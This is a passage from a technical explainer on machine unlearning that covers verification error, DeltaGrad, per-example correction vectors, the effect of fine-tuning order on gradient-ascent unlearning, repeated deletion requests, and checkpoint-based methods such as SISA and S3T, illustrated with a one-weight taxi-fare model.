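Thudi and colleagues measure success by *verification error*, the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. Measuring it requires retraining, so they also derive a substitute called unlearning error:

η² · (‖wₜ − w₀‖ / t) · σ · (t² − t)/2

Here t is the number of updates, and σ is the largest curvature in any direction, averaged over training. The η² should be η, because the gradients add up to the distance traveled divided by η. The extra factor of η doesn't affect comparisons at a fixed learning rate. The formula also has no term for the forgotten example, so it can be used to compare training procedures but not to identify which examples are hard to forget.

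According to the formula, the unlearning error should be smaller if training takes fewer steps, stays closer to the starting weights or keeps to flatter regions of the loss. Training for fewer steps did reduce the error, but it also reduced accuracy. Weight decay didn't help consistently, because it pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward their starting values.

Thudi and colleagues instead add a penalty on the standard deviation of the model's output scores. This discourages widely spread scores, so the weights don't have to move as far. When they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, the penalty lowered verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 while accuracy stayed at about 92%. Image classifiers lost more accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a moderate penalty cut unlearning error from 132 to 98 and accuracy from 77.1% to 73.2%. The strongest penalty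 cut unlearning error to 11.5, but accuracy fell to 34.7%.

Across 160 training setups, the correlation between unlearning error and verification error was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100. These tests were much easier than ordinary unlearning because the retrained model started from the same partly trained weights as the original and saw the same mini-batches in the same order, skipping only one. With amnesiac unlearning, Thudi and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 and 0.81. Since two quite different methods gave similar results, the measured error probably comes mostly from the two runs drifting apart after the skipped mini-batch.

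#### Verification error when the seed varies

If retraining may use any seed, distance from one retrained model is a misleading measure of unlearning. In the two-valley example with random starting weights, half the retrained models end at −1 and half at +1. Two independently retrained models are 0 apart half the time and 2 apart otherwise, so their average distance is 1. A useless procedure that always returned w = 0, the top of the hump, would also be 1 away from every retrained model. It would score as well as retraining on verification error and better on squared distance.

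Thudi and colleagues avoid this by pairing the runs. They fix the starting weights and match each order of the full data with the same order minus the forgotten example. They prove that the average verification error over these pairs limits how far apart the distributions of unlearned and retrained weights can be. Both runs in a pair must use the same seed, though the seed can vary between pairs.

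The proof assumes mini-batches of one example and an unlearning step that depends only on the starting weights and the order. It also treats leftover hardware randomness as a small blur around each run's final weights. If that blur is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the bound is informative only if the average verification error is below about 1.65σ. The small-blur assumption is doubtful for real networks, since Summers and Dinneen got different networks from rounding differences alone.

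A small verification error also does not reliably indicate protection against attacks. Thudi and colleagues compared this error with a score for how confidently an attacker could identify the forgotten image as training data, using 27 training setups with amnesiac unlearning. The correlations were −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100.

### Replaying the stored path

Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020), in *DeltaGrad*, save the weights and the gradient at every step, then use them to speed up a replay of training without the deleted examples. At each step, the replay needs the gradient on the retain set at its new weights. DeltaGrad estimates the gradient on all the data and subtracts the gradients of the few deleted examples, which it computes exactly. The estimate is

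old gradient + B · (new weights − old weights)

where B is an approximation of the Hessian. It comes from recent steps at which DeltaGrad computed the gradient in full. With one weight, B would simply be the change in the gradient divided by the change in the weight. These full calculations take place throughout an initial period and then at regular intervals, which keeps the approximation errors from building up.

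Wu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks faster than the fraction of data deleted, while the distance between the original and retrained weights is roughly proportional to that fraction. The proof requires a small learning rate, a small deletion, limits on the gradients and on how quickly the curvature changes, and a loss that curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction.

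With mini-batches of size B, the bound includes another term, 1/B^(1/4), which is 0.25 for the usual 256 examples. Halving it requires mini-batches 16 times as large. Wu and colleagues used mini-batches of 10,200 or 16,384 examples for logistic regression. In those experiments, DeltaGrad was up to 6.5 times faster than retraining, and its weights were less than 0.0001 away from the retrained weights after deletions of up to 1%.

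For neural networks, Wu and colleagues added a check to DeltaGrad. If the gradients and weights of the two runs differ in opposite directions, the loss curves downward between them, which makes differences between the runs grow. In that case, DeltaGrad computes the full gradient instead of estimating it. On a network with one hidden layer of 300 units, it also computed full gradients for the first quarter of training and for every second step after that. This limits the speedup to a factor of 1.6, and the measured speedup was about 1.4. The distance from the retrained weights stayed small, but the convergence proof doesn't cover this version. Wu and colleagues also tested a much deeper network, with 152 layers, but trained only its last layer, which again amounts to logistic regression.

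### One vector for each example

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, do most of the work before anyone asks for a deletion. For each training example, they compute an estimate of how the final weights would change without it. Each time the example appears in training, they take

(η/b) · (its gradient at that step)

and multiply it by I − ηH for every later update. The example's vector is the sum of these results over all epochs. Deleting the example then means adding its vector to the final weights, and deleting several means adding several vectors.

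The method doesn't require building or inverting a Hessian, because software can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector directly, with about as much computation as a gradient. Unlike the Newton step, it also doesn't require the model to be at a minimum. But it assumes that retraining would use the same starting weights and data order.

For one epoch of the taxi model, trip D's vector is 0.05 × (−12) × 0.75 = −0.45. Adding it to 1.0375 gives 0.5875, the exact answer. After 100 epochs, the methods give very different results:

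| Procedure | Weight after deleting trip D |
| --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 2.37 |
| Retraining, with trip D's place left empty | 2.04 |
| Subtracting stored updates | −4.70 |
| Single-gradient unlearning | −57.63 |
| One vector per example | 2.16 |

The vector now covers only about two-thirds of the distance, because the Hessians of later mini-batches still include trip D's curvature. Influence functions have the same flaw, which is usually minor in a large dataset.

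#### When the error stays bounded

In a network, the error depends on ρ, the largest factor by which one update can multiply a difference. Qiao and colleagues prove a bound proportional to ρ raised to the number of updates, for a learning rate that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If ρ is below 1, old errors shrink. If ρ is 1.2, as with a curvature of −2 and η = 0.1, that power reaches a number with 2,376 digits after 30,000 updates.

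A smaller learning rate limits this growth, but it also limits the fading, since 1 − ηh approaches 1 as η approaches zero. The proof doesn't formally require convexity, but Qiao and colleagues say they know of no popular non-convex problem that meets all its conditions. In their experiments, learning rates above 0.1 could increase the error substantially.

One experiment used a small convolutional network with 21,840 weights on handwritten digits. After 30% of the data was deleted, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss on the forget set was 0.74, compared with 0.96 for logistic regression. The network's deletions were certified by adding noise, but the certificate guarantees little at ε = 100 and δ = 0.1.

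Forgetting 20% of the data one image at a time took 0.027 seconds in total, while retraining after every request would have taken about 690 seconds by the paper's figures. But preparing the vectors took 534 seconds, so the overall time saving was about a quarter.

#### Storage

All these methods except single-gradient unlearning need a lot of storage. The table gives estimates for a network with 11 million weights, 30,000 updates and 42,500 training images, at four bytes per number.

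| Method | What the developer keeps | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-gradient unlearning | Starting weights | 44 megabytes |
| Amnesiac unlearning | Every update | 1.3 terabytes |
| DeltaGrad | Weights and gradient at every update | 2.6 terabytes |
| Hessian-free method | One vector per image | 1.9 terabytes |

Graves and colleagues argue that storage usually costs less than retraining. A company could also use the space for full checkpoints and restart training from one of them. For the Hessian-free method, computation is a bigger problem than storage at this scale. Preparing a vector for every image would take more than a billion Hessian-vector products, compared with 30,000 updates for training itself. Qiao and colleagues suggest keeping one vector per user instead of one per example, which would reduce both storage and computation.

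The stored records also contain information about the training data, so a deletion has to cover them too. Qiao and colleagues suggest that users could keep their own vectors and submit them with a deletion request.

### Why the order of later updates matters

If the model has one weight and the curvatures are fixed, the order of later mini-batches does not affect the final shift, because each factor 1 − ηh is an ordinary number. With several weights, the factors are matrices, so the order in which they are multiplied can change the final shift.

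Suppose the taxi company adds a second weight for the number of suitcases. Trip F covers 1 km with no suitcase, and trip G covers 1 km with one suitcase. With η = 0.5 and mini-batches of one trip, the two update matrices, written row by row, are

F = [0.5, 0; 0, 1]

G = [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5]

Multiplying them in the two possible orders gives

F first, then G: GF = [0.25, −0.5; −0.25, 0.5]

G first, then F: FG = [0.25, −0.25; −0.5, 0.5]

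Suppose an earlier trip, which the company later has to delete, had raised the distance weight by 1 and left the suitcase weight unchanged. If F comes first, the remaining effect is +0.25 on the distance weight and −0.25 on the suitcase weight. If G comes first, it is +0.25 and −0.5. The deleted trip and its original update are the same in both cases, and the loss is convex, but each order requires a different correction. The company can't choose the right one without knowing the order. The same problem arises on a larger scale when developers fine-tune a language model in several stages.

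## Language models fine-tuned in different orders

Developers first pre-train a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it in several rounds to follow instructions, solve math problems or refuse certain requests. Each round uses its own data and starts from the weights the previous round produced. Someone who receives the finished model often doesn't know the order of the rounds.

Yu, He, Goyal and Arora (2025) study how this order affects unlearning in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. *Retrain equivalence* means that the unlearned model makes the same predictions as the retrained model, even if their weights differ. They ask whether *local* methods, which compute gradients only on the forget set, can achieve it. Local methods are attractive for language models because their running time depends on the size of the forget set, which is tiny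 compared with the training data. The simplest is gradient ascent, which takes training steps in the opposite direction to raise the loss on the forget set.

### Two stages of ridge regression

The theorem replaces the language model with a linear one. Training has two stages, A and B. Each is a ridge regression whose penalty pulls the weights toward the result of the previous stage:

minimize ‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

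Here X holds the inputs of the stage, y the correct answers, θ the weights and μ the strength of the pull. The first stage starts from zero. The best weights have a formula:

θ = (XᵀX + μI)⁻¹(Xᵀy + μθ_prev)

Suppose the taxi company trains this way with μ = 1, using trip A (1 km, 3 euros) in one stage and trip C (1 km, 1 euro) in the other. Training on trip A first moves w to 1.5 and then to 1.25, while training on trip C first moves it to 0.5 and then to 1.75. Fitting both trips at once, with a penalty that pulls w toward zero, gives 1.33 regardless of their order.

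The company uses gradient ascent with η = 0.1 to forget trip A. Each step pushes w further from 3, the value that fits trip A perfectly. Retraining on trip C alone gives w = 0.5, regardless of the original training order.

| Ascent steps | w if trip A came first | w if trip A came last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| 7 | −0.41 | 0.56 |
| 20 | −8.77 | −5.41 |

Both models pass close to 0.5, one after about four steps and the other after about seven, so no single number of steps works for both.

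### The gap between two histories

With many weights, let Δ₀ be the difference between the two original models. The forget set's correct answers cancel when we subtract one model's ascent step from the other's, so after t steps the difference is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) · XᵤᵀXᵤ

where Xᵤ holds the inputs of the k forget examples. This is the rule for ordinary descent with the sign reversed, so positive curvature now drives the models apart. For example, take a direction in which the gap grows by 10% per step. A gap of 0.05 reaches 5.9 after 50 steps.

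The proof turns this into a statement about predictions:

1. The formula for each stage makes Δ₀ a linear function of the correct answers in A and B. If those answers come from a continuous distribution, the two orders give identical weights with probability zero.
2. For the same reason, Δ₀ almost surely has a component in the *forget span*, the set of directions in weight space that the forget inputs cover. Ascent enlarges only this component and leaves the rest of Δ₀ alone.
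3. The component grows by at least a factor of 1 + ρ per step. Here ρ is an average of M's growth rates in different directions, weighted by how much of the squared initial gap lies in each.
4. A random test set at least as large as the forget set almost surely registers a gap in every direction of the forget span, so the models' predictions diverge along with their weights.
5. After enough steps, the growing part of the gap is at least twice as large as the constant part.

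From then on, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least

σ²‖PΔ₀‖² / (4m) · (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

where PΔ₀ is the part of the gap in the forget span, m is the number of test examples and σ measures how strongly they register that part. With ρ = 0.1, the last factor is about 13,800 after 50 steps.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the two unlearned models can't both behave like the retrained one. The theorem supports this only with a further step, because the retrained model can also depend on the order. If the company deletes a few examples from stage A, retraining on the rest of A and then B gives different weights from retraining on B and then the rest of A, so each unlearned model has a different retrained model as its target. The distance between the targets is fixed, while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing, so after enough steps at least one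 must miss its target. The theorem still allows both to be close to their targets after a few steps.

The loss is convex and training involves no randomness, so the path dependence arises only because the first stage's data affects the second stage solely through the weights.

The exponential growth is best understood as a property of gradient ascent, with training order as one of several possible sources of the initial gap. The factor I + M would enlarge a gap between two seeds as fast as a gap between two training orders. Yu and colleagues saw this when they repeated one experiment with four seeds. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few unlearning steps and then widened steadily.

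### Moving the forget set through fine-tuning

The experiments use four fine-tuning stages:

| Stage | Examples | Epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | 4,000 | 10 |
| Facts about invented authors, from TOFU | 4,000 | 4 |
| Worked solutions to school math problems, from the GSM8K dataset | 8,000 | 2 |
| Fixed-form refusals (the forget set) | 4,500 | 2 |

The other three stages always keep this order, while the refusals come first, second, third or fourth. Yu and colleagues trained all four versions of five base models: Llama models with 1, 8 and 13 billion weights, and Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion. They applied gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO separately to each version, which gave 60 unlearned models. NPO makes smaller updates as an answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model. SimNPO omits the comparison with the original model.

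This design avoids the theorem's problem of having two correct answers. The other stages keep their order, so all four versions share one retrained model, apart from differences due to the seed. If the four unlearned models all behave differently from one another, at most one can match the retrained model.

Models fine-tuned in different orders behaved differently during unlearning, often within a few steps. For the two largest models, the drop in GSM8K accuracy after unlearning varied by about 20% depending on the order, even though their learning rate for unlearning was half that of the smaller models. For both of the smaller Llama models, two versions started with nearly identical predictions on the forgotten and retained prompts but still diverged. A developer therefore can't predict the course of unlearning from the original model's predictions alone.

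The effect is largest in the 14-billion-weight models, but the evidence for it is also weakest there. Yu and colleagues measured variation across random seeds only for small models, because fine-tuning one 14-billion-weight model took about a day on four high-end graphics processors.

They also didn't include a retrained model among their 20 fine-tuned ones, although they had trained one for each base model. When the refusals come last, the model just before that stage has been trained only on the other three stages. Comparing the unlearned models with it would have shown how far each was from retrain equivalence.

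#### The recency effect

Forgetting was usually slowest when the refusals came last, which Yu and colleagues call the *recency effect*. They name one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method in their main results, Qwen2.5-1.5B with SimNPO, where forgetting was still slower than average when the refusals came last. With NPO, the effect held at every learning rate they tried for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only at the larger rates for a Llama model.

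The cause is unclear. Yu and colleagues suggest that models fit the last stage's data especially well because the learning rate falls toward the end of training. But they restarted the learning-rate schedule at every stage, so the learning rate fell the same way at the end of each one. The last stage differs in that no training follows it.

The taxi model may partly explain the language-model results. If trip A comes last, w ends at 1.75 instead of 1.25, which is closer to the value that fits trip A. This makes the error on trip A smaller, which in turn makes each early ascent step smaller. If trip C comes last, it undoes part of trip A's effect before unlearning starts. This can't be the full explanation, because language models with nearly the same starting predictions also diverged.

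Models that forgot more slowly often had less damage to their other abilities, so some of the differences between orders may only reflect how far each model had moved through the same process. Comparing models at the same level of forgetting, instead of after the same number of steps, would help to separate speed from the final outcome. Speed can't explain all the differences, though, because at a high learning rate the version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had learned the refusals last was both the slowest to forget them and the most damaged.

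Exact unlearning can also be easy when forgetting is slow. Gradient ascent takes longest when the refusals came last, but that order is the easiest for a developer who saved the weights before the refusal stage, because they can load those weights.

#### Forgetting one wording or both

Another experiment tested whether unlearning one wording of an answer also suppresses a paraphrase. Yu and colleagues used 40 prompts, each with three answers: a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on one set of answers at a time, in all six possible orders. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the two compliant wordings.

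In four of the six orders, only the targeted wording became less likely. In the other two, both wordings became less likely than the refusal. Those were the only two orders in which the model had learned the targeted wording first. This pattern may not be general, since the test used one model and 40 prompts, but it shows that the method alone doesn't determine how far forgetting spreads.

Yu and colleagues call the narrow result "superficial forgetting" and describe it as often undesirable, which makes sense if the goal is to remove a harmful behavior. If the goal is retrain equivalence, however, the narrow result is closer to the target. The other wording belongs to the retain set, so a retrained model would have learned it and should still assign it a high probability.

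### Three properties that conflict

Yu and colleagues summarize their argument as an "impossibility triangle". When a model has been trained in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: locality, retrain equivalence and *path independence* (working without knowledge of the training history).

They discuss two options. A developer can give up locality and train on retained data too, but the amount of retained data needed tends to grow with the complexity of the data. Alternatively, researchers can give up retrain equivalence and judge unlearning by several practical measures.

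A third option is to give up path independence and use the order of the training stages when unlearning. The company that trained a model can easily record this order, but someone who only downloads the weights usually can't find it out. Besides knowing the order, the developer needs a way to calculate the right correction, such as the vectors that Qiao and colleagues compute for each training example.

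The triangle is broader than the theorem, which covers gradient ascent on a squared loss. The theorem doesn't cover NPO, or methods that combine ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, where the descent can shrink the gap again.

Locality can prevent retrain equivalence even when training isn't split into stages. The taxi model trained on all four trips at once has w = 2.4, and deleting trip D should give 2. If the company had recorded every trip twice, the weight would still be 2.4, but deleting one copy of trip D should give 36/16, or 2.25. A method that uses only the current weight and trip D's gradient gets the same inputs in both cases, so it can't return both answers.

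One extra number, the sum of squared distances, is enough to tell the two cases apart. It is 10 in the first case and 20 in the second, and it provides information about the training data that the weight doesn't contain. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) gives an impossibility result for methods that use only the forget set, then studies in general how much information about the training data a model must retain to make such deletions possible.

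*Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) presents a method that stores such sums for a ridge regression on top of a fixed network and subtracts the deleted data's contribution, as the taxi company can. The result is the same as retraining, whatever the order of additions and deletions. The triangle's problem doesn't arise because the method solves for all the retained data at once instead of in stages. Like Guo and colleagues' last-layer method, it can't remove anything the fixed network has learned.

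### How the model learned the facts

The wording of training data, like its order, affects later removal. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught language models the same invented facts in different wordings and then applied the same unlearning methods. They scored the trade-off between forgetting the target facts and keeping the others. A score of 0.5 means that both sets of facts disappear at about the same rate.

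Facts were harder to remove if the model had learned them from three paraphrases instead of one text. Paraphrasing only the retained facts, or paraphrasing everything, made unlearning easier. The largest obstacle was training text that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. When a passage combined several facts about a person, attempts to remove just one almost always scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.6 or more when each text contained a single fact. Putting each fact in its own sentence helped substantially, as did removing all the facts in a passage together.

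These results show that removing the same facts from two models can cause different amounts of collateral damage. Wu and colleagues suggest that facts from one passage become linked inside the model, so a gradient step to remove one also affects the others. This isn't path dependence in the strict sense, because the models were trained on different texts and the retrained models would differ too.

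Unlearning also depends on whether the model learned a fact in pre-training or fine-tuning. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) collected 28,600 questions about real facts that a Llama model with 8 billion weights could already answer. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on all of the questions, then ran unlearning on both the original and the copy. The table shows the results of gradient ascent on the least popular 5% and the most popular 5% of facts about cities. Overlap measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer. A second language model judged accuracy.

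| Model and forgotten facts | Overlap on forgotten facts | Accuracy on forgotten facts | Overlap on retained facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trained only, rare | 0.69 → 0.48 | 0.58 → 0.37 | 0.87 → 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.99 → 0.35 | 0.77 → 0.51 | 0.99 → 0.93 |
| Pre-trained only, popular | 0.77 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.87 → 0.86 |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.94 → 0.21 | 0.86 → 0.26 | 0.99 → 0.73 |

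For popular facts, the pre-trained model's share of correct answers fell after unlearning, but its overlap score rose. The model probably just worded its remaining correct answers more like the references. Borisiuk and colleagues interpret the higher overlap score as the model getting better at the facts it was supposed to forget, but the drop in their own accuracy scores is evidence against this.

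The fine-tuned version lost much more of the knowledge targeted for unlearning, even though it had just been trained on those facts. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that process both images and text. Knowledge from fine-tuning dropped sharply within the first epoch of unlearning, while knowledge from pre-training faded much more slowly.

This does not necessarily contradict the recency effect, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yu and colleagues kept the amount of training on the forget set the same and varied what came after it. Borisiuk and colleagues added a stage of training on facts that the model already knew. A recent fine-tuning stage may be easier to reverse than pre-training, but still harder to reverse right away than if other fine-tuning comes first.

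The meaning of "hard" also differs between studies. *Form and Function* (2026) finds that with optimizers that keep a memory of past training steps, recent data are easier to unlearn, since older data have had more time to influence both the weights and the optimizer's memory. It measures difficulty by how much intervention is needed to restore the state that training would have reached without the deleted data. The recency effect instead concerns how fast the model's probability of giving a certain answer falls, which can be slow even when the model is close to the retrained one.

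### Repeated deletion requests

Unlearning is itself a further stage of training, so a second deletion request starts from weights that the first one has changed. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, studied long sequences of requests on image classifiers. Each request covered either a random 1% of the training images or one whole class. *Plasticity collapse* is their name for a model's gradual loss of the ability to forget, and it takes two forms:

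- **Forward failure**: later requests work less well than earlier ones.
- **Backward failure**: the model again recognizes images that it had forgotten, without seeing them again.

In tests on forgetting random images, all five methods showed forward failure. On average, accuracy on the last forget set was 33.2% higher than when the same method handled a single request. In tests on forgetting whole classes, two methods that relabel the forgotten images at random mostly avoided forward failure but showed backward failure. One of them, SalUn, made the model forget most of the classes in requests 35 to 60, but the model later recognized them again.

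These figures use a single unlearning request as the baseline, not a retrained model, so higher accuracy isn't necessarily worse for random images. Backward failure is easier to interpret when the request covers a whole class, because a retrained model would never have seen that class.

Shi and colleagues explain both failures with a linear model. Each request multiplies the weights by

I + M_F − λM_R

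and then adds a fixed shift. M_F comes from the forget set, M_R from the retain set, and λ sets how much weight the retain set gets. Without the last term, this is the factor from Yu and colleagues' theorem, except that M_F now changes with each request. If the requests share a direction in which the forget term dominates, the weights tend to grow exponentially along it. At 10% per request, 60 requests would multiply them by about 300.

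Real networks don't show this runaway growth, so Shi and colleagues argue that something must offset it. Later updates may avoid the shared direction, which makes later requests fail, or they may reverse earlier updates, which brings forgotten data back. In their experiments, updates became smaller as later requests began to fail, and they moved away from the main direction of earlier updates.

But growth can't be the whole explanation, because plain fine-tuning on the retain set, one of the five methods, also showed forward failure. It has no ascent term, and in the linear model its factor is I − λM_R, which shrinks differences at ordinary step sizes. Part of the measured change in direction also results from how the main direction is estimated. Shi and colleagues estimate it from all the updates together, so the large early updates influence it most, and the small later ones are likely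 to fit it less well.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) applied five unlearning requests in a row to a model trained on TOFU, using NPO together with training on retained data. The model lost significantly more of its general usefulness than when each request started from the original model, despite similar forgetting. Under the paper's assumptions, a request also changes the weights more when it follows a related one.

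In Shi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the updates shrank. Both results may reflect the same trade-off between forgetting and usefulness. Shi and colleagues define plasticity collapse on the assumption that the model stays useful, so the trade-off appears as poor forgetting, whereas the TOFU comparison holds forgetting roughly constant, so it appears as lost usefulness.

If several deletion requests are waiting, the developer can choose their order. In *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the original model fixed and vary only this order. Suppose a single weight starts at zero, and each request multiplies it by 0.8 and then adds a shift. If the two shifts are +1 and −1, the weight ends at −0.2 when +1 comes first and at +0.2 when −1 comes first.

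Ten unlearning requests have more than 3.6 million possible orders. If each update shrinks earlier differences between models, the developer can concentrate on the last few requests. If updates enlarge those differences, as gradient ascent does, the first request still affects the final model.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a damped Newton step and found that stronger shrinking made the result depend more on the most recent requests. This makes a good order easier to find, but not necessarily the best one. They prove that deciding whether any order reaches a given distance from the target is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof holds even if every request is a single gradient step on a strictly convex loss, although it uses updates that shrink differences less as the number of requests grows.

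## Retraining from saved checkpoints

For the largest models, retraining from scratch takes too much computation to be a routine response to deletion requests. Developers can reduce the work by saving checkpoints during training and restarting from the last one that the deleted data did not affect.

### What size costs

The research organization Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. The run used about 246 million hours of computing on H100s, graphics processors (GPUs) made for AI, and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. These figures are rough because they are based partly on vague public statements by xAI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the run's carbon emissions at about 73,000 tons, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the number of weights or the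 length of training for several of their largest models, so outsiders have to estimate them.

Training costs for frontier models are growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. On that trend, a comparable run one year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.7 billion.

Retraining a model still costs less than developing it, because the company repeats only the final run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of selected models. Epoch AI later found that final training runs made up less than half of spending on computing for research and development at all three companies it examined.

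Shortcuts that use curvature scale even worse than retraining does. The Hessian of a network with 11 million weights has about 120 trillion entries. Because the matrix is symmetric, only about half of them need to be stored, but those still take up about 240 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting the matrix by the standard method takes on the order of 10²¹ operations. With ten times as many weights, the matrix would have 100 times as many entries and take 1,000 times as much work to invert, while one pass over the same data would take only about ten times as much computation.

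Methods that multiply the Hessian by a vector don't have to store the Hessian, but an exact product over the whole retain set takes at least as much computation as one training pass over that data. If a language model saw its training text only once, a single product takes about as much computation as retraining, and a Newton step usually needs many products.

### Splitting the data before training

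Bourtoule and colleagues accept that some retraining is necessary and arrange the original training so that each deletion requires less of it. Their method is called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated":

1. Divide the training data at random into S equal *shards*, with each example in exactly one shard.
2. Divide each shard into R equal *slices*.
3. For each shard, train a separate model on the first slice and save a checkpoint. Continue training on slices 1 and 2 together, save again, and keep adding slices until the model has trained on the whole shard. The models for different shards never exchange gradients.
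4. To classify something new, run all S models and take a majority vote.

To delete an example, the developer finds its shard and slice, loads the checkpoint saved just before that slice was added, and retrains from there without the example. The other S − 1 models stay as they are.

Retraining from the checkpoint is exact unlearning because the checkpoint never depended on the deleted example and the later stages are repeated without it. The loss doesn't have to be convex, and the repeated stages can use new random choices. However, "exact" here means equivalent to retraining the whole ensemble by the same procedure, and that ensemble can be much less accurate than a single network trained on all the retained data.

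#### The expected cost of one request

Bourtoule and colleagues measure retraining computation by the number of examples a model processes, after checking that training time is proportional to that number. Splitting the data into S shards alone reduces the computation for one deletion request by a factor of S, because only one shard's model needs retraining.

Slicing saves less. With four slices and the same number of epochs at each stage, the stages account for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a shard's training.

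| Slice with the deleted example | Stages to repeat | Share of the shard's training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 90% |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | 40% |

If the example is equally likely to be in any slice, the average is 75%. In general, stage i accounts for a share 2i/(R(R + 1)) of the training. The developer has to repeat it if the example is in any of the first i slices, which has probability i/R. Multiplying the two and adding up over all the stages gives

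expected share = Σ 2i² / (R²(R + 1)) = 2/3 + 1/(3R)

Even a very large number of slices saves at most a third of the computation needed to retrain a shard, because a deletion is most likely to affect the later stages, which also process the most data. With 20 shards and 50 slices, one request is expected to take 1/20 of 67.3%, or about 3.4%, of the computation for full retraining, a speed-up of about 30 times.

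#### Measured speed-ups

Bourtoule and colleagues report much smaller speed-ups for 20 shards and 50 slices, because their figures apply to batches of requests. A batch of K random requests affects, on average, a share 1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ of the S shards. The table compares their figures with what this formula gives for sharding alone.

| Dataset | Requests in the batch | Reported speed-up | From sharding alone | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
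| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 | 3.0 | Under 2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 | 1.7 | Under 2 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 39 | 1.36 | 1.2 | 19.45 |

The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The drop in accuracy is so large because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so with 20 shards each model trains on about 64 images per class, compared with about 3,000 on SVHN. Averaging the models' scores instead of counting votes recovered about 4.4 points of the lost accuracy on average.

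Transfer learning helped more. Bourtoule and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet without SISA, then used it as the starting point for SISA on CIFAR-100. With ten shards, top-5 accuracy fell by less than one point and top-1 accuracy by about four. But SISA can't unlearn any of the ImageNet data used to train the starting network. Applying a Newton step to the last layer of a fixed network has the same limitation.

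The advantage over retraining everything disappears at about three requests per shard. With 20 shards, 60 random requests affect about 95% of them. A forget set of 10% of the data, as in the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, would include many examples from every shard. Bourtoule and colleagues expect far fewer requests in practice, on the order of one per million examples, based on Google's experience with the right to be forgotten.

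A company that can predict who will ask for deletion can group those people's data in a few small shards. In a simulation of three countries with different deletion rates, this reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this grouping could make predictions less fair, for instance if people who face discrimination are more likely to withdraw their data.

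### Switching off layers in a language model

Running 20 full language models for every answer would take a lot of computation. In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) adapt SISA to fine-tuning with a system called S3T. It uses LoRA, which keeps the pre-trained weights fixed and trains a small correction to each layer. For a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA can build the correction from two thin matrices, training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

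S3T first trains the correction in the last layer on slice 1. It then freezes that correction and trains the one in the layer below on slices 1 and 2, and so on down the network. If someone asks to delete an example from slice 3, the developer switches off the third correction and all later ones. The first two can stay because they were trained without slice 3. Switching off corrections requires no retraining, but the model also loses what it learned through them from examples that nobody asked to delete.

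A deletion request that affects slice 1 would switch off every correction. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train several copies with the slices in different orders, such as 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the 2-3-4-1 copy keeps its training on slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next deletion is from slice 2, the 3-4-1-2 copy keeps its training on slices 3 and 4. Path dependence is useful here because each order leaves a different part of the training intact.

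Once every slice has lost an example, no copy has a usable first stage and the company has to retrain from scratch, even if it has more copies than slices. With five shards of four slices each, this takes about 72 random requests on average. With only one order per shard, the system fails when every shard has lost an example from its first slice, after about 46 requests. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SISA without retraining stopped working after about 40 requests. Over 1,000 requests on CIFAR-10, deletions took 2.8 times as long with SISA as with S3T, and 25 times as long with full retraining.

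Before any deletions, S3T reduces accuracy very little. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models to follow instructions and tested them on general knowledge and reasoning. The table gives each model's average score across eight tests, or seven for Llama3-8B.

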